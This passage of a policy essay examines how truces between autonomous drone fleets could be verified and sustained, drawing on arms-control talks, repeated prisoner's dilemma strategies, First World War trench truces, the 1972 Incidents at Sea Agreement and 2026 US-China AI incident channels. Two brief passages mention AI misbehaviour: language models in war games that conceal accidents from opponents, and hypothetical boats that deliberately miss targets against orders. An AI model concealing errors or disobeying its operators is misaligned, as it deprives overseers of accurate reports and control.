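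Ukraine's government said the country produced more than two million drones in 2024, most of them remotely piloted. One truck can carry dozens, and a software update may change the role of any of them. They differ most from missiles when inspectors have to confirm their elimination. Inspectors can watch workers cut up a missile and know it is gone, but after they watch somebody delete a program, many other copies may still exist.

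Large uncrewed vessels are closer to missiles in this respect. They need docks and cranes, a navy may own only a few dozen of them, and satellites can follow them in and out of harbour. A truce between fleets could begin with a count of vessels, but inspectors would still not know what the software would do at sea.

The nuclear record is mixed. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Counting the missiles was no harder than before, but Russia was no longer willing to allow it.

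### The talks in Geneva

Inspectors also need a rule to check against. Two governments can write one into their own truce, but states are still discussing a general rule for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and no inspectorate. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to continue this work for two more years.

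According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a group of government experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, to draft an instrument without deciding its nature in advance. In 2028 the group will report to the parties and recommend whether they should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The group works by consensus, so any single government can block that recommendation.

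The conference compromised on the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Reuters reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The United States had proposed a non-binding document with a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Brazil and five other countries had asked for a draft protocol in 2027.

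The experts can build on a set of elements that they agreed on in September and the conference endorsed. Under these, states should limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation, and should be able to stop or disable a system where feasible. Inspectors could check a timer or a boundary more easily than respect for the principle of distinction.

The definition would be harder to work with because it leaves out weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the timing. Whether a weapon is covered may therefore depend on what somebody decided before a particular attack, which outside monitors are least able to see. Sealed records could supply that evidence, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped its references to traceability,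 as well as to predictability, reliability and explainability. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention, where one country couldn't block the rest. A treaty made that way might be stricter, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the main military powers might stay out. No dedicated treaty on autonomous weapons exists yet to verify, and the experts may still recommend a non-binding text in 2028.

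## What can stop one incident from ending a truce?

Inspectors will miss a few rogue machines, and in a large fleet at least one vehicle is likely to keep fighting after the truce begins. If two governments want their truce to survive this, they have to decide beforehand how they will react. Under the law, the victim of a serious violation may denounce the truce but doesn't have to, and the right choice depends partly on what the other side is likely to do next.

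### One error between two copycats

Game theorists study such choices with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate (in a truce, hold fire) or defect (attack) without knowing the other's choice. If both hold fire, each scores 3 points. If both attack, each scores 1. If only one attacks, the attacker scores 5 and the victim 0. In a single round, attacking scores more whatever the other player does, so two players who think only of that round both attack and get 1 point each. Players who meet repeatedly can do better, because each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

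A player using the strategy called tit for tat holds fire in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The strategy won both computer tournaments that the American political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Two players who both use it hold fire in every round and average 3 points a round. The table shows what happens if one of State A's boats fires by mistake in round 2.

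| Round | State A | State B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds fire | Holds fire | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Attacks by mistake | Holds fire | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Holds fire | Attacks | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Attacks | Holds fire | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Holds fire | Attacks | 0 | 5 |

Each state keeps punishing the other for the last attack, although only the first attack was a mistake, and their average score falls to 2.5 points a round. A further error may end the feud, or it may start a run of rounds in which both attack. In a long game with rare random errors, the states spend a quarter of the rounds in each of the four combinations and average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points. Better engineering doesn't raise that average unless it eliminates errors, because feuds last longer when errors are rarer.

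Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's 1992 calculation implies that, with these payoffs, a state should ignore one attack in three, at random. A feud then has a one-in-three chance of ending after each attack, so it lasts three rounds on average, including the error that started it. If each state errs in 1 per cent of its moves, both average about 2.97 points, close to the score for full cooperation.

### What forgiveness costs

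An aggressor who knows that the victim sometimes forgives can attack on purpose and blame a malfunction. He scores 5 points in that round instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round he holds fire, even if the victim retaliates. She does so two times in three, and he loses 3 points each time, or 2 on average, which cancels his gain. The victim loses 3 points in the attack and wins back only 1.33 on average by retaliating. If she forgave half of all attacks, the aggressor would gain half a point on average from each one.

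Forgiving one attack in three is therefore the most a government can do without rewarding attacks, and even this lets its rival hurt it at no net loss. In 1995, Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod tested a strategy that avoids this problem. A player who has attacked by mistake accepts one retaliation without answering it, and then both go back to holding fire. The player gains 2 points from the attack and loses 3 from the retaliation, so faking an error leaves it a point worse off. In a real truce, compensation might replace the retaliation, as long as the owner had to pay more than the attack was worth.

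This works only if the side that erred knows it made a mistake. When State A's underwater vehicles misclassified State B's jamming as a hostile act, neither side thought it owed the other anything. Even a side that knows may keep quiet. In Payne's nuclear games, none of the language models told its opponent about an accident.

Instead of forgiving attacks at random, a government can also ask for the logs and count the incidents. Suppose the two navies expect about one genuine malfunction every 100 days. If malfunctions are independent, the chance of three in one week is about one in 18,000. A third claimed malfunction that week therefore deserves much less patience than the first, unless a shared cause such as a bad software update explains all three.

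### Truces in the trenches

Axelrod used the sociologist Tony Ashworth's research to study cooperation between enemies on the Western Front of the First World War. In quiet sectors, the same small units faced each other for weeks, and many stopped trying to kill one another. They left each other alone at mealtimes. Gunners shelled the same place at the same hour every day, so the other side knew when to take cover. Snipers fired repeatedly at one spot on a wall to show what they could do if the truce broke down.

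French troops told a British officer that they never fired first but returned two shots for every one that came over. If the other side had also doubled its fire, two shots would have brought four in reply and the exchange would have escalated. Axelrod suggests that the firing usually died down because the other side did not double the count again and many of the shots missed.

These truces also survived accidents. Once, when German shells landed near British troops during a quiet spell, a German soldier climbed onto his parapet, shouted that he was sorry and hoped nobody was hurt, and blamed the Prussian artillery. Standing where the British could shoot him made his apology more credible, because an aggressor could have shouted the same words from cover.

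The generals wanted to end the truces but had trouble detecting them, because a battery could meet its daily quota by firing at an empty field. Raids ended most of the truces. Headquarters ordered parties of 10 to 200 men into the enemy's trenches, and a unit could not easily fake a raid, since a successful one brought back prisoners and a failed one left casualties. Raids also came without warning and provoked revenge, and the old routines of limited retaliation could not contain them.

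### Could the systems keep a truce among themselves?

The soldiers had made no formal agreement, and many on both sides never spoke to each other. Two fleets of trained machines might fall into a truce the same way, but only if they are likely enough to meet again. With the payoffs above, that chance must be at least two in three, because an attacker gains 2 points now and stands to lose 3 next time. Boats that circle the same gas platform for months would meet this condition. A drone that destroys itself when it attacks can't face the other side again, but its owner can, so the designers would have to score the whole fleet's results over months.

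Some evidence suggests that programs can learn this kind of restraint. In an experiment published in 2020 by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did the same, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Nobody had programmed them to retaliate and then resume cooperating. But the programs had to play each other for hundreds of thousands of rounds in a stable, simulated market to learn this, and hostile navies will not train their boats together.

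A truce that machines reached by themselves would be a kind of disobedience. Generals in 1915 could not tell which shells their gunners had meant to miss, but a modern vehicle can record every shot and its intended target. A navy that found its boats missing their targets on purpose would treat this as a fault and retrain them. It would be right to do so, even if the fault had saved lives, because nobody could predict when boats that ignored their orders would start attacking again.

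Human authorities would still have to authorise the truce, because under the Hague Regulations an armistice is an agreement between the belligerents. Restraint that each side's systems had learned from their training data would not be an agreement, and could at best make it easier to keep a truce that people had already concluded.

### Promises and programs

James Fearon, a political scientist, asked in 1995 why governments fight when war is so costly that some settlement must leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Both sides may prefer a settlement to war, but neither can rely on the other's promise if either would later gain by breaking the settlement and nobody can enforce it.

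Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, war would cost each of them 10, and each has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each side, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40. Now suppose that whoever strikes first wins three times in four. A surprise attack is then worth 75 − 10 = 65, and no division of 100 can give both sides 65, so at least one side always does better by attacking. If a first strike wins only 55 per cent of the time, it is worth 45, and neither side gains by attacking when the territory is split equally. Measures that make surprise less useful, such as keeping swarms far apart, may therefore do more for a truce than stronger promises.

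Computer programs can sometimes commit themselves in a way that governments can't. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. One program cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both score 3, even in a single round. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched scores at most 1, so neither gains by switching alone. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

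His program is fragile, because a single extra space in one copy would make both defect. Mihály Bárász and colleagues described a more flexible version in 2014, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Such proofs are practical for short programs but not currently for large trained networks.

Adversaries lack this option mainly because they hide their code. Even if they published it, neither could easily confirm that the other was running it at sea. Two navies could perhaps disclose only a checkpoint program like the one Mittelsteadt proposes, set to block every first shot during a truce. That would be a real commitment if each side could verify the other's program, though even identical programs could misjudge which side had fired first.

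### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's bows and pointed guns at each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It limited nobody's fleet and required no inspections. It prescribed manners:

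- Ships operating near each other keep "well clear" and follow the international rules against collisions.
- Ships that are watching another ship don't embarrass or endanger it.
- Nobody simulates an attack by aiming weapons at a passing ship, launches objects towards it or shines lights on its bridge.
- Aircraft crews take the greatest care when they approach the other side's ships and aircraft.
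- Each side gives notice, normally three to five days, of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- The navies report collisions and other incidents to each other through their attachés, and officers meet every year to review them.

Serious incidents became rarer, and in October 1973 the two fleets crowded the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war without a clash. The agreement was not the only reason, since relations between the two governments were already improving when they signed it. It also had gaps. It contained very little about submerged vessels, and in 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the American carrier *Kitty Hawk*. It covered the high seas but not territorial waters, where Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

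The first gap matters most for fleets like A's and B's, which met under water. Owners of cheap uncrewed boats also have less reason to support the rules, because they have less to lose in a collision. Both navies wanted the rules because a captain who cuts across another ship's bow risks his own crew.

### An agreement for uncrewed fleets

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2021 that states negotiate an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They also suggested marking autonomous vehicles and putting some areas off limits to them. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, held a workshop on the idea. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, helped to pay for the project and describes the workshop in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. Officials, military officers and AI specialists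 played through a crisis set in the South China Sea in 2030, with different agreements already in place.

A draft paper for the workshop found that existing rules between the United States and China fit uncrewed vessels badly. According to Founders Pledge, the two countries' 2014 memorandum seems to exclude such vessels from its definition of a military vessel. The memorandum relies on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which defines a warship partly by its crew and commanding officer. If an uncrewed boat isn't a military vessel, the rules on how military vessels should behave towards each other may not protect or bind it.

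Marking vessels as "uncrewed" would help an officer who needs to know whether anybody is aboard before he fires. This is more useful than marking them as "autonomous". The workshop's organisers treated remotely piloted and autonomous systems as one category, because the difference between them is software that nobody can check from a distance. But an opponent can also use an "uncrewed" mark to identify vessels it can attack without killing anybody, and a dishonest owner can paint the mark on a crewed boat or leave it off an empty one.

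Keep-out distances are easier to verify. In the talks before the 1972 agreement, the Soviet side wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused, so the text says only "well clear". A machine has to be given a specific distance because it lacks an experienced officer's understanding of that phrase. The right distance depends on how much time the two sides want to gain. The speeds below are rough examples.

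| What is approaching | Speed | Time to cross 2 nautical miles | Distance covered in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed boat | 40 knots | 3 minutes | 6.7 nautical miles |
| Torpedo | 50 knots | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 8.3 nautical miles |
| Propeller drone | 100 knots | 1 minute 12 seconds | 17 nautical miles |
| Anti-ship missile | 600 knots | 12 seconds | 100 nautical miles |

A distance of seven miles would give two crews ten minutes to talk about an approaching boat, which seems workable on the open sea. In a narrow strait, zones that wide would overlap, and missiles travel too fast for any practical distance to give the crews ten minutes.

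### Calling the other side

A hotline is most useful in an incident when it lets one side explain a movement before the other can misread it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader took most of a day to reach Washington and be translated, so the two governments set up a hotline the following year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces had attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate.

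A hotline can't help if one side refuses to answer. China suspended a line with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. During the suspension, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and China refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the defence ministers. The two countries agreed to restore the line in November 2023, but have made limited use of it. Governments may treat answering as a favour to withhold during a quarrel, when they are most likely to need the line.

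In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. After Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the text. China's version, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has almost the same wording but uses the term "AI".

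Neither text defines an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. An autonomous gun with no AI in it could start a crisis and still fall outside both texts. Stan also quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* were mostly concerned with other dangers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. He said both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling each other, and probably technical staff. A government owns its naval drones, so it doesn't need a company to report incidents involving them,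 but it has more to hide. Triolo also thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

The US and Chinese militaries are working on a separate arrangement. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). China's one-page statement gave few details, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes. A working group of defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the Pentagon reported talks about exchanging information promptly but no specific agreement, according to UA.News. Neither side seems to have announced signing the memorandum. It is unclear which of the two channels the countries would now use to explain an autonomous boat firing by mistake.

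Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. There seems to be no public report that the dialogue held its planned November session or that anyone has used or tested the channel.

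Bessent also told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua reported Xi saying only that the two countries should keep AI under human control. No written statement contains the agreement on military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even if both leaders meant it, the word "major" leaves a large gap, because the danger to a truce is a minor action by one machine that other machines respond to.

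Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Deeks's example of two fleets meeting is one such scenario. Both governments could use the channel to discuss what each would want to hear in the first hour after such an encounter, and who would be authorised to say it.

### The first twenty seconds

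A hotline can stop a government from retaliating, but it is too slow to stop an exchange already under way between machines. A call takes minutes if the staff are at their desks and hours if a leader has to approve the message. B's missiles sank A's vehicles within moments of the warning shots, too soon for any call to have saved them.

Suppose one vehicle fires a single shot by mistake, and each side's vehicles then answer every shot with two more after two seconds. If the ammunition lasts, the tenth answer comes 20 seconds after the mistake and consists of 1,024 shots. If vehicles instead answer only half the shots they receive, each with a single shot, the exchange averages two shots, including the mistake. If they answer two-thirds, which matches Nowak and Sigmund's rule, it averages three. The exchange dies out when each shot draws fewer than one in reply on average; above one, it grows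 until somebody runs out of weapons or targets.

Financial markets have already used a pause of this kind. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes, and automated trading accelerated the fall. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to recover. The exchange could halt both buyers and sellers, but no operator at sea can halt both sides, so each navy would have to build the pause into its own vehicles and trust that the other had done the same.

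Several of the measures that the CNAS workshop discussed, according to Founders Pledge, could be built into the systems before they sail, including a declared "shoot second" posture, standard signals of autonomy, areas where both sides restrict autonomous systems, and basic rules of responsible behaviour. A "shoot second" posture would have kept A's vehicles from firing their warning shots, but it would not have restrained B's, which did shoot second and sank a whole fleet. The posture gives no protection after an accidental first shot unless something also limits the reply.

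For uncrewed vehicles with nobody nearby to protect, the basic rules could therefore include:

1. The vehicle returns less fire than it received, and none at an opponent that has stopped or is leaving.
2. After one exchange it moves away and holds its fire for a fixed time, for example ten minutes, unless a human commander orders otherwise.
3. It alerts its owner at once, and sends an agreed signal if it detects a fault in itself.
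4. It treats an unfamiliar act, such as jamming, as a reason to keep its distance and call its owner.

People would switch these rules on when they authorised the truce and could switch them off if it collapsed. A crewed ship could keep its close-in guns on automatic throughout the truce, because shooting down a missile gives the other side's vehicles no attack to respond to.

The pause is the hardest of these rules for a navy to accept, because an aggressor who knows about it gets ten minutes in which the vehicles won't shoot back. The aggressor could fire once, wait for the return fire and then destroy the remaining vehicles during the pause. A navy could limit this by applying the pause only to the vehicles that took part in the exchange and keeping others out of range. In a real attack, it would still lose some vehicles that firing immediately might have saved, so it has to decide before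 the truce begins how many it is willing to lose by keeping the pause.
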